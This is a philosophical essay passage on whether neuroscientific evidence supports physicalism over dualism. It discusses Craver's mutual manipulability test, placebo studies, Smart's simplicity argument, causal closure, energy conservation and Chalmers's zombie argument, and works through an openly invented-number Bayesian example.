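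The distinction matters in a dispute about the prefrontal cortex. Some theorists think that seeing is activity in the visual areas. They can allow that the prefrontal cortex helps to keep the brain aroused, and so makes that activity possible. Others think that prefrontal activity is what makes an experience conscious, and they can say that the visual areas merely supply the input. Both can accept that damage to either region might disturb vision, so such a disturbance doesn't settle which view is right.

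Mckilliam uses a radio to explain how influences can differ. Cutting the mains silences the radio, but it also turns off the fridge and the lights. The on/off switch affects only the radio but has just two settings. The volume knob gives fine control, and turning it a little lets someone predict what turning it further will do. Mckilliam compares the primary visual cortex to the switch, because it seems to determine whether other visual areas are working, and compares the face area in the fusiform gyrus to the knob. The face area still needs the rest of the brain, since nobody thinks that a face area kept alive in a dish would see faces.

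Enabling conditions usually make experience possible without determining its content. The brain's oxygen supply, for example, doesn't determine whether someone sees a face or stripes. Swinburne's comparison of the brain to a light bulb's socket therefore fits the effects of propofol better than those of stimulating the motion area in monkeys, which differed from column to column. His wider view, that brain events cause particular experiences in the soul, fits both.

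Even if changing something gives precise control over an experience, that thing may not be a constituent of the experience. Mckilliam points out that an experimenter can precisely control what colour a person sees by changing the colour of the object in front of her. Scientists treat that object as a cause of the experience, not as part of it. A dualist can say the same about the visual cortex. It would be a later cause in the process that starts with the object, and the experience would be its nonphysical effect.

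### Craver's test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a way to tell constituents from mere causes. He had biological mechanisms in general in mind, and his leading examples came from neuroscience. According to his mutual manipulability test, what a part does is a constituent of a larger process if three conditions hold:

1. The part belongs to the system that carries out the process.
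2. Changing what the part does changes the process.
3. Changing the process changes what the part does.

Spatial memory in rats is an example. Rats with a disabled hippocampus do badly in a maze they used to know, and when healthy rats run through a familiar maze, neurons in the hippocampus become active. Craver also used the test to exclude the rise in blood flow to a brain region that is working hard. He argued that this rise is not part of the mechanism, because someone could still do the task if an experimenter prevented the rise (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*).

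Mckilliam thinks consciousness researchers already reason this way. Seeing a face activates the face area, and stimulating the face area changes how faces look. A picture of a face fails the test because changing someone's experience of the picture does not change the picture.

The third condition has caused the most trouble. Craver borrowed his notion of changing something from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which an experimenter testing whether X affects Y must change X in a way that can affect Y only through X. But a whole cannot change unless some of its parts do, so anything that changes the whole must also act on its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists partly of certain cells releasing potassium. A touch sets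 off both the folding and the release, but it does not act on the cells through the folding. Read strictly, then, no experiment can meet the third condition, and Craver's account implies that nothing is a constituent of anything.

One response is to accept that wholes and their parts cause each other, as Bert Leuridan does. He concludes that constitution is a kind of two-way causation. Most philosophers who work on mechanisms reject this, because a whole overlaps with its parts and changes at the same time as they do, whereas ordinary causes are separate from their effects and come first. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead repair Woodward's theory, but they find that on the repaired version, mutual manipulability alone is not evidence of constitution.

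For the hippocampus this is a fairly technical problem, since everyone agrees that the hippocampus is part of the rat. It matters more for the mind, because interactionist dualists believe that brain states and experiences cause each other, so they also expect the two to be mutually manipulable. Mckilliam gives a physical example of the problem. Lighting a candle changes how much oxygen is in the room, and removing the oxygen puts out the flame, but people don't usually count the oxygen as part of the flame. The first condition, that a constituent must be a part, excludes such cases. But a physicalist cannot simply assume that brain activity is part of an experience, because dualists deny this.

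Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, offer a new test that avoids intervening on the whole. They treat a process as a path from an input to an output. If someone taps a certain roundworm on the head, for example, it backs away. A neuron counts as a constituent of this response if

- the neuron is active when a tap makes the worm retreat,
- blocking the neuron prevents or alters the retreat,
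- stimulating the neuron produces a retreat, and
- the activity is of the same kind and strength in all these experiments.

The last requirement, that artificial stimulation match a neuron's natural firing pattern, is a useful standard for brain stimulation in general. If the neuron fires in bursts after a tap, making the worm turn with a steady train of artificial pulses proves little. The thalamic current that roused anaesthetized monkeys came fairly close to meeting this standard, because its frequency was near the cells' own firing rate in waking animals. Penfield's electrode usually produced activity very unlike natural firing.

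Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test finds only intermediate causes, so that explaining something by its constituents becomes a kind of causal explanation. They add that the test can never show that something is *not* a constituent. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the revision reduces constitution to causation, but she thinks mechanistic explanations do not need a separate relation of constitution.

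If these critics are right, the new test can't settle the dispute about the mind. In research on experience, the input might be a picture and the output an observable response, such as the words "I see a face". The test can show that activity in the visual cortex lies on the path between the picture and the words. Interactionists and epiphenomenalists both accept this. Interactionists think a non-physical experience lies on the same path, while epiphenomenalists think the experience is a side effect that causes nothing. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* offers somewhat more hope, arguing that combining inhibition with stimulation might identify some, though not all, of the neural activity that constitutes consciousness.

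### Placebos and therapy

Some dualists point to evidence that the mind also influences the brain, such as placebo pain relief. In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave a placebo to people recovering from dental surgery, and some of them felt less pain. When the researchers then gave these people naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, their pain increased. Naloxone did not increase pain in people whom the placebo had not helped. Apparently the expectation of relief had made the brain release its own opioids.

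Obsessive-compulsive disorder is another example. People with it have intrusive fears, for instance of contamination, and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing their hands. In the 1990s Lewis Baxter, Jeffrey Schwartz and colleagues in Los Angeles scanned patients before and after about ten weeks of behavioural therapy without drugs. In those who improved, the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, used less glucose after the therapy. The drug fluoxetine had a similar effect. The groups were small, and later studies have not always found the same change.

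Schwartz taught his patients to regard a compulsive urge as a false message from the brain and to do something else until it weakened. In *The Mind and the Brain* (2002), written with Sharon Begley, he argued that the patients' mental effort was a force in its own right and had changed their brains. According to the website Closer to Truth, the philosopher Matthew Owen makes a similar point with the example of signing a cheque. He says it can matter in law that someone's conscious intention to sign caused the neural events that led to her signing.

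Physicalists expect these effects. If an expectation is a brain state, it can affect other parts of the brain, including cells that release opioids. If patients practise resisting an urge for ten weeks, their brains should change, as they would with any other learning. In ordinary scanning experiments, as Mckilliam describes them, researchers likewise set up conditions that elicit a mental state and look for what changes in the brain.

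In these studies, researchers gave people a pill and told them something about it, and therapists talked to their patients and set them exercises. None of them directly altered an expectation or an effort of will. Everything they did was physical, so the results can't show that the mind acted on the brain as something separate from it.

Physicalists should also expect that interfering with the brain will interfere with the placebo effect, and it does. In 2010 Peter Krummenacher and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the prefrontal cortex of healthy volunteers, which stopped a placebo from relieving their pain. A painkiller normally works better if the patient knows she is getting it. In 2006 Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues found that this advantage was smaller in Alzheimer's patients whose frontal lobes were working badly.

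An interactionist can reply that the mind needs the prefrontal cortex to pass its expectations on to the rest of the brain. But if both sides can explain the results, the results don't support dualism over physicalism. They would if they showed an expectation changing the brain in a way that no earlier physical event could account for. That would be a counterexample to causal closure, and neither the placebo studies nor the therapy scans come close to providing one.

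### Which claims the cases establish

In *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kriegel lists six possible explanations of why experience and brain activity are correlated. Brain activity might cause experience, experience might cause brain activity, or something else might cause both. The other three replace "cause" with "constitute". Physicalists think that brain activity constitutes experience. Idealists think that experience constitutes brain activity. Some philosophers think that a more basic kind of thing, neither mental nor physical, constitutes both.

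The interventions rule out two of these as complete explanations. Experience can't be the only cause, because the researchers changed the brain first. A common cause would need something like Leibniz's God to make the experimenter press the button just when the subject's experience was about to change. Unless such a being exists, the cases establish that changes in the brain cause changes in the mind, as well as that mental states correlate with brain states. The evidence for the causal claim is as good as the evidence that aspirin relieves headaches.

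The claim that no mental difference occurs without a physical difference is harder to establish. In nearly all the experiments, researchers change the brain and then look for a change in experience. To test the claim directly, they would have to put a brain into exactly the same state twice and check whether the experience was the same, which nobody can do. But if the brain were only an instrument that the mind uses, we would expect exceptions, such as clear thinking in drunk people. These have not turned up, which makes the claim probable. The support is strongest for perception, mood and memory, and weaker for abstract thought, which electrodes have hardly ever evoked.

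The cases leave open whether mental states *are* physical states. Kriegel considers two kinds of observation that might show whether brain activity causes experience or constitutes it. One is timing, since a cause normally comes before its effect, whereas H2O is present at the same time as the water it constitutes. But a person can time her own experience only by introspection, which itself takes time. To correct for the delay, researchers would need to know whether the brain activity behind introspection causes the introspective state or constitutes it, which is the same question again.

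Causation can also involve a chain of intermediate steps. Chemists can trace the reactions between striking a match and the flame, but no steps connect H2O to water, because water is H2O. If brain activity caused experience through intermediate steps, researchers could look for them. But physicalists expect no such steps, and neither do property dualists who think a basic psychophysical law links brain activity to experience.

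Kriegel doubts that any experiment could separate the two views, but admits that he may only be failing to imagine one. Until someone thinks of one, physicalists who want to rule out property dualism have to rely on arguments from parsimony and causal closure.

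## Arguments from dependence to physicalism, and the dualist replies

In 1959 J. J. C. Smart wrote that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He chose materialism anyway, because it was simpler. Physicalists also argue that their theory makes the evidence more probable than dualism does, and that physical events have only physical causes.

### Smart's argument from simplicity

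Smart's paper, which MIT's *J.J.C. Smart, “Sensations and brain processes”* (2015) reprints in part, begins with Occam's razor, the principle that a theory shouldn't assume more than it needs to. Science seemed to him to be showing that organisms are physical mechanisms, with sensations the one thing left out. Saying that sensations correlate with brain processes would still treat them as something separate, because a thing can't correlate with itself. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, for example, but not the burglar with himself. Smart called the leftover sensations "nomological danglers" because they would hang from the network of scientific laws without being part of it. Herbert Feigl introduced the term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*.

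His argument has four premises:

1. Each kind of experience regularly accompanies some kind of brain process.
2. If experiences are brain processes, this requires no extra laws. If they are something else, basic psychophysical laws must link the two.
3. When two theories fit the facts equally well, the one that assumes fewer basic things and laws is more likely to be true.
4. Physicalism and dualism fit the facts equally well.

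Smart compared dualism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who thought God had created the earth about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence can refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves the shape of every fossil unexplained. Smart thought that dualists likewise had to accept their psychophysical laws without explanation.

The correlations are less neat than Smart supposed. Lycan (2009) points out in *Giving Dualism its Due*, using Daniel Dennett's example, that everyone who believes a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square has something in common, but nobody expects to find "Frenchman" neurons. This is a fair point about beliefs, though Smart never claimed such correlations for them. Melnyk's version of the argument, in his chapter for Internet Infidels, avoids the problem because it requires only that some distinctive neural activity occurs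 whenever a person is in a mental state. That activity can differ from one person to another.

Jaegwon Kim objected that identities don't explain correlations. Suppose pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Then asking why pain occurs whenever C-fibres fire is asking why C-fibres fire whenever C-fibres fire. For Kim, the identity only rewrites the question. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued in 1999 that an identity doesn't have to do more. They imagined future historians, some studying Mark Twain and others Samuel Clemens, who are amazed that the two lives match in every detail. Once they learn that Twain was Clemens, no coincidence remains, and it would be odd to ask why Twain was Clemens. Even if Kim is right that removing a question isn't the same as answering it, the physicalist is left with fewer unexplained facts, which is all Smart's argument requires.

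The simplicity argument for physicalism requires simplicity to be a sign of truth. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober has identified two ways simplicity can count as evidence. Sometimes the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable. If two students hand in the same essay word for word, the match is far more likely if they copied one source than if they worked separately. In other cases, a model with fewer adjustable numbers predicts new data better, because a very flexible model also fits chance variation in the old data. Neither seems to apply here. If a dualist's laws tie every experience to a brain state, her theory and physicalism make the same predictions about both existing and new data.

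Melnyk also gives a reason to favour physicalism before looking at the evidence from brains. Rocks, plants, weather and stars have all turned out to be physical or physically realized. This is some evidence that minds are too, just as finding that all other plants run on biochemistry is some evidence that carnivorous plants do. Some reply that minds are a special case, but Melnyk says it was also surprising that the rest of nature turned out this way. Aristotle thought the heavens and the earth had different basic constituents, and as late as 1925 C. D. Broad could plausibly doubt that physics would account for chemistry. The induction has some force, but a dualist can say that the past successes explained how things behave, and that explaining why an ache hurts is a different task.

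### Is dualism a hypothesis at all?

Dualists object most to the premise that the two theories fit the facts equally well. Lycan believes that simpler theories are more likely to be true, but says that simplicity can decide between theories only when nearly everything else is equal. Dualists have described many features that seem to distinguish experiences from brain processes, so physicalists must show that these differences are illusory before appealing to simplicity.

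Feser (2009), in *Churchland on dualism, Part III*, argues that it is confused to apply Occam's razor to dualism, because Plato, Aquinas and Descartes were trying to *prove* that the mind is immaterial, not offering the soul as the best explanation of some data. He compares their arguments to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody judged by whether it explained the evidence better than its rivals.

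Smart had already granted part of this, since he said simplicity decides the matter only if no cogent philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism. But Feser overstates the point when he concludes that arguments like Churchland's have no force. Philosophers have disputed the proofs of dualism for centuries, and someone who is unsure whether a proof works can reasonably give weight to independent evidence about its conclusion.

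Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, argues that many dualists believe in the soul because they are directly aware of it, so it doesn't matter to them how little it explains. A possible answer, found in Smart's paper, is that a person can truly report that someone is in the room without knowing that it is the doctor. Similarly, people may be aware of themselves and their sensations without being aware of what these are made of.

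### How many psychophysical laws?

Smart objected to the kind of law dualists need as well as the number. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but only about simple things such as particles. A basic law connecting an ache with an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike anything else in science. Melnyk adds that there would have to be a huge number of such laws, and that they raise questions nobody can answer, such as why an experience goes with one brain state and not another. Nor can anyone explain why non-physical minds need brains at all, when they might mostly interact among themselves, taking in signals from the senses and sending commands to the muscles.

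David Chalmers, the best-known defender of such psychophysical laws, hopes in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) for a small set of simple ones from which all the particular connections between brain and experience would follow, as a few equations cover both magnets and radio waves. He compares his proposal to that of nineteenth-century physicists, who failed to explain electromagnetism mechanically and added electric charge to the list of basic properties. But he could only speculate about what the psychophysical laws are, and nobody has yet written down one that predicts what a given brain will experience.

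If he is right, dualists posit perhaps one or two more basic laws than physicalists, which is a small disadvantage if there is a good argument for dualism. Physicalists who accept an identity theory must also eventually say which brain activity is pain and which is seeing red. Melnyk says his puzzling questions don't arise for physicalists, who posit no such laws. Yet they still face Levine's explanatory gap. A physicalist can say that asking why a brain state is painful is like asking why Twain was Clemens, but few people find that answer as satisfying for pain as for Twain.

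### Lycan's defence of dualism

Lycan had been a materialist for forty years when he wrote his paper, and he says he will never have any sympathy for dualism. But after playing a committed dualist in a seminar, he concluded that the arguments for materialism fail just as the arguments for dualism do. He chose to defend substance dualism because property dualism claims less and so must be easier to defend.

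Churchland's argument from neural dependence supposes that, for dualists, the mind needs the brain only for sensory input and for carrying out decisions. One critic questions whether any dualist ever held this. Descartes knew that the mind depends on the brain in detail, and Feser adds that Descartes attributed sensations and emotions to the union of mind and body. But Descartes made an exception for pure understanding, so he would still have difficulty explaining why alcohol impairs reasoning.

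Lycan then sketches what the brain might do for a separate mind. The pattern of light on the retina contains much less information than the resulting visual experience, so the brain might do the enormous amount of conversion required. The mind might also need the brain for complicated reasoning, just as most people need a physical calculator for it.

This explains why brain damage disrupts thinking. Like the instrument theory, though, it explains anaesthesia badly, because a person whose calculator breaks is still awake. Lycan can say that the mind needs the brain to be conscious as well as to calculate, but the dualist he describes would then hold a view close to Swinburne's.

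Feser prefers to compare the brain to the ink in a written word. Smearing the ink may make the word unreadable, but chemical analysis can't reveal whether "bark" means the sound of a dog or the skin of a tree. He thinks brain activity may likewise be necessary for thought but can never be sufficient. Physicalists agree that the ink alone doesn't fix the meaning, but they would add that the meaning comes from how speakers use the word, which may itself be physical.

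Lycan thinks the most damaging objection to dualism is that nobody has a good model of how something outside space could move a body. He replies that philosophers have no good theory of causation in general, and he suggests that dualists put the mind in space, where it seems to be, in the head behind the eyes. Isaac Newton had suggested something similar. The rule that two physical things can't occupy the same place wouldn't apply to an immaterial mind. A location would also explain why a mind moves one body and not another. Lycan doesn't insist that the mind has no parts, so split-brain patients are less of a problem for this version of dualism than for Descartes's.

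He accepts that the resulting picture is implausible, but says that calling a view implausible isn't an argument against it. At the end he concedes that the charge of implausibility may not be irrational.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Each theory's probability before the evidence (its prior) is multiplied by the chance of getting that evidence if the theory is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the theory's probability given the evidence (its posterior).

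In the calculation below, the evidence is that experience varies with the brain in the detailed ways that drugs, electrodes and injuries have shown. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that one of the four theories is true.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of the evidence | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Property dualism with psychophysical laws | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
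| A mind that uses the brain only for input and output | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transmission theory | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.76, so the posterior for physicalism is 0.40 / 0.76, or about 0.53. The transmission theory has a likelihood of 0.5 because it fits the losses that brain damage causes but would also lead us to expect some gains. The theory that the mind uses the brain only for input and output is almost ruled out.

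The evidence has made physicalism more probable, but only by making two of its rivals less probable. The ratio of its probability to property dualism's was 4 to 3 before the evidence and remains so. No amount of similar evidence would change this ratio, because both theories predict such evidence with certainty. The same would be true of Swinburne's view.

Moreland illustrates the tie with an imagined discovery that people whose mirror neurons are damaged can't feel empathy. (Mirror neurons fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another act.) A physicalist can say that the feeling is the firing of those neurons. A property dualist can say that the firing produces a non-physical feeling in the brain, and a substance dualist can say that it produces a non-physical feeling in the soul. Moreland notes that the Nobel laureates Francis Crick, Roger Sperry and John Eccles knew the same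 neuroscience, but Crick was a physicalist, Sperry a property dualist and Eccles a substance dualist.

A physicalist could object that the table makes the evidence too probable on property dualism. The psychophysical laws might have been different, and nothing in the idea of a non-physical experience implies that *every* experience depends on the brain. Melnyk's question about why a non-physical mind would need a brain at all can then be treated as evidence for physicalism. Suppose half of the property dualist's prior of 0.30 goes to laws that tie every experience to the brain, and half to looser laws that give the evidence a probability of only 0.1. The probability of the evidence on property dualism is then 0.55. The posteriors become 0.64 for physicalism and 0.26 for property dualism, a ratio of about 12 to 5.

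But the property dualist can reply that physicalism needs the same adjustment. Physicalism alone doesn't imply that the mind depends on the brain rather than, as Aristotle thought, the heart. Physicalists therefore gain from this adjustment only if they had more reason than dualists to expect a thoroughgoing dependence on *some* organ. They probably did, since physicalists, unlike dualists, have to expect the mind to depend on something physical. How much they gain depends on how much of the dualist's prior probability belongs to the looser laws, and nobody has a principled way to decide that.

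Smart's appeal to simplicity, Melnyk's induction and arguments for dualism can also enter the calculation through the priors. Someone who thinks an argument like Chalmers's has a good chance of being sound should start with a higher probability for property dualism, and it will still be more probable than physicalism after the brain experiments.

### Causal closure

The third argument doesn't compare probabilities. David Papineau gives a version of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

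1. Mental events have physical effects, as when a pain makes someone pull her hand away.
2. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is the causal closure of the physical.
3. The physical effects of mental events don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes.

So mental events are not separate from the physical causes of behaviour. Papineau says in *The Problem of Consciousness* that without closure, everyone could happily be an interactionist like Descartes.

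Meixner (2005), in *Physicalism, Dualism, and Intellectual Honesty*, warns against confusing two closure principles. On the strong principle, whatever has a physical effect is physical. Physicalism follows directly from this, but dualists who believe that minds move bodies have no reason to accept it. On the weak one, a physical event can have a non-physical cause as long as it also has a physical cause. This is easier to believe, but it leads to physicalism only if physicalists also rule out physical events having both kinds of cause.

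Papineau uses history to answer the complaint that physicalism is a philosophical fashion. In the seventeenth century, physicists thought that only the impact of one piece of matter on another could move anything, and Leibniz saw that this left no way for Descartes's immaterial mind to move the body. Newton's followers also recognized forces that act at a distance, and many of them accepted mental and vital forces too.

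By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had accepted the conservation of energy. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that a special life force would make perpetual motion possible. If it could briefly switch off a body's weight, one could raise the body without doing work and then get work out of its fall. Papineau thinks that conservation still left room for mental forces, but only if they obeyed strict laws and did not arise spontaneously. Twentieth-century research on nerve cells turned most scientists against even law-governed mental forces, because it found no effects that ordinary physical forces couldn't explain. Philosophers began to argue for physicalism in the 1950s, soon after most scientists had rejected mental forces.

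So closure is a conclusion from experience, and every law of physics could be true even if closure were false. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives an example from billiards. A cue ball sends the eight ball towards a pocket. One ghostly substance is about to stop the ball, but a second prevents the first from acting. The ball drops into the pocket just as it would in a world without ghosts, and no energy is gained or lost. Yet the second substance is one of the causes of the ball going in, because without it the ball would have stopped. The philosopher Sophie Gibb has explored a dualist theory on which minds influence the body in roughly this way, though it is hard to think of evidence that would favour her theory over physicalism.

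On common interpretations of quantum mechanics, some physical events have no sufficient cause, which may seem to give dualists an easier reply. Lycan suggests that they could treat the mind's influence as probabilistic. Papineau answers that closure can cover chances too, if earlier physical events fix how probable each outcome is. A mind that made a difference would then have to change those probabilities. Meixner thinks that some supposedly chance events in the brain might really have non-physical causes. But if a person's decisions regularly brought about an outcome that physics gives a 50% chance, physics would be wrong about the chances in her brain.

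### Energy and the soul

Many physicalists have argued against dualism more directly, from conservation of energy. An immaterial mind would have no energy, they say, so it could move a neuron only by creating energy, which would violate conservation. Leibniz made a similar argument from momentum, and Dennett repeated the energy version in 1991.

According to Lycan, Edward Averill and B. F. Keating argued in 1981 that the conservation laws come in weaker and stronger versions. Physicists use only the weak ones, which are compatible with a mind acting on matter, and the strong ones take for granted that this never happens. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, develops the point mathematically. In modern physics, conservation is local. It holds or fails at each place separately, and at each place the energy obeys

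∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = s

Here ρ is the density of energy at a place, and ∂ρ/∂t is how fast it is rising. J is the flow of energy, ∇·J is how fast energy is flowing away, and s is how fast any outside influence adds energy. If nothing acts from outside, s is zero, and energy at a place can change only by flowing in or out. A mind that pushed on a neuron would make s nonzero in a few places inside a head, but energy would still be conserved elsewhere.

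Emmy Noether proved that energy is conserved if and only if the laws of physics are the same at all times, and momentum if and only if they are the same in all places. A nonphysical mind would act only on a particular brain during a particular period, so its influence would vary with time and place, and conservation would fail where it acted. Pitts concludes that Leibniz's objection begs the question, because anyone who assumes that energy is conserved in the brain has already assumed that no such mind acts there. Measurements on steam engines don't justify that assumption, since dualists don't claim that minds act on steam engines.

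He is equally critical of dualists who try to keep the conservation laws. Meixner argues that a mind could affect the brain without changing the total amount of energy in the world. But if energy vanished in one place and appeared in another without passing between them, it would violate local conservation of energy in both places. Meixner's stronger argument is that conservation applies only to closed systems, and that no physicist has shown that the physical world is closed.

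Pitts thinks general relativity provides a better objection to dualism. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point of space and time, Einstein's equations require that number to be the same everywhere and always. No human mind acts everywhere and always, so the influence would have to be zero. Pitts doesn't claim that the simplest case represents all the others. Property dualists face the same difficulty if they think experiences affect behaviour. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* gives the example of someone who eats a second helping of pizza because it tastes so delicious, when her body alone would not have led her to eat it.

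### Looking at neurons

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, whom Pitts quotes, says that the mind's effects on energy might be too small to notice, though he thinks dualists should give some reason to believe this. The biologist David Wilson tried to work out how small the effects could be. He considered several ways a mind might make a neuron fire, such as opening the channels that let sodium into the cell or releasing transmitter at a synapse. In each case, the smallest disturbance that would work was significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. If Wilson is right, a mind's influence couldn't fall within quantum uncertainty, and would have to break physical laws in a way that sufficiently fine measurements could detect.

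Nobody has detected any such break, which is evidence for closure, but its strength depends on where people have looked. Much of what physiologists know about how neurons fire comes from single cells, often in slices of tissue in a dish, where a dualist wouldn't expect a mind to act. Nobody has followed every influence on the neurons of a person making a decision. A dualist can therefore still claim that breaks occur where nobody has looked, but fewer such places remain as research continues, and nothing found so far suggests that neurons in a living brain follow different rules.

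The evidence from drugs, electrodes and lesions adds little here, because it concerns how changes in the brain affect experience, not what makes neurons fire.

### Two causes, or none

Someone who accepts closure can still reject the conclusion by denying that experiences affect the body, as epiphenomenalists do. Papineau, whom Lycan quotes, replies that if both views fit the data, scientists should prefer the one that unifies mind and brain. So the closure argument depends on simplicity, at least against epiphenomenalists.

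The same is true if a dualist says behaviour has two full causes, as a prisoner's death might if two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. On this view a neural event and a non-physical pain both make the hand pull away, and either would have been enough. Lycan calls the idea "silly and stupid" but can find no evidence against it. Meixner says that wanting economical explanations is no reason to think double causes don't occur. That seems too generous to the dualist. Two fatal shots are a rare coincidence, but on this view the coincidence would happen with every action. And if the neural event is always enough, the hand would have moved without the pain, so the dualist has gained little over the epiphenomenalist.

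Physicalists who accept realization without identity face a milder version of the problem. If a brain state realizes a headache but isn't identical to it, then taking an aspirin seems to have two causes, the headache and the brain state. Kim pressed this objection hard. Papineau's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual answer, that the two causes are not independent, because the headache has to exist given the brain state.

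### Why Chalmers accepts the evidence

David Chalmers accepts the results of all these experiments. On his view, psychophysical laws tie experience so closely to the brain that, in the actual world, two people whose brains were organized in exactly the same way would have the same kinds of experience. On this account, propofol ends experience because, under these laws, a brain in that condition has none. Experiments on anaesthesia and stimulation help identify the laws, but no result of the usual kind could count against his view.

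Chalmers's case for dualism rests on what we can conceive. He asks us to imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a living person that talks, works and complains of toothache but has no conscious experience. Chalmers argues that this description contains no contradiction, however carefully one thinks it through, and that what is conceivable in this demanding sense is possible. But if a zombie is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee that there is any experience. In Melnyk's story, the creator who had made all the neurons and put the laws of physics into effect would still have to do something more to produce experience. Chalmers concludes that physicalism is false, even if no zombie has ever existed.

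Physicalists can reply as Smart did to the objection that one can imagine turning to stone and still having aches. Smart answered that one can also imagine that lightning isn't an electrical discharge, but it is. On this view, people can think about a toothache by feeling it or by describing neurons, and neither way of thinking reveals that both are about the same event. So people can conceive of the toothache without the neural event, or the reverse, though neither could exist without the other. Dualists answer, following Saul Kripke, that the cases differ. Someone who imagines lightning without electricity is really imagining something else that looks like lightning, but anything that feels exactly like a toothache *is* a toothache. Many physicalists accept this difference and explain it by the special way people think about their own experiences. Much of the dispute is now about whether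 that explanation is good enough.

Meixner offers a shorter argument in the style of Descartes. As far as our concepts go, my present experience could exist without anything physical existing. No physical event could, so my experience isn't physical. An argument of the same form would show, falsely, that lightning isn't an electrical discharge. As far as our concepts go, a flash of lightning could exist without any electrical discharge existing, and no electrical discharge could. What seems possible depends on how one describes the event, and Meixner's two premises describe it differently.

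Chalmers's argument is also a problem for dualists who want experience to affect behaviour. A zombie does everything its conscious twin does, including writing books about consciousness, and for the same physical reasons. If closure is true, the conscious twin's experiences seem to play no part in what he writes. Chalmers admitted this in 1996, and he has looked for ways to avoid it, such as suggesting that experience belongs to the inner nature of physical causes.
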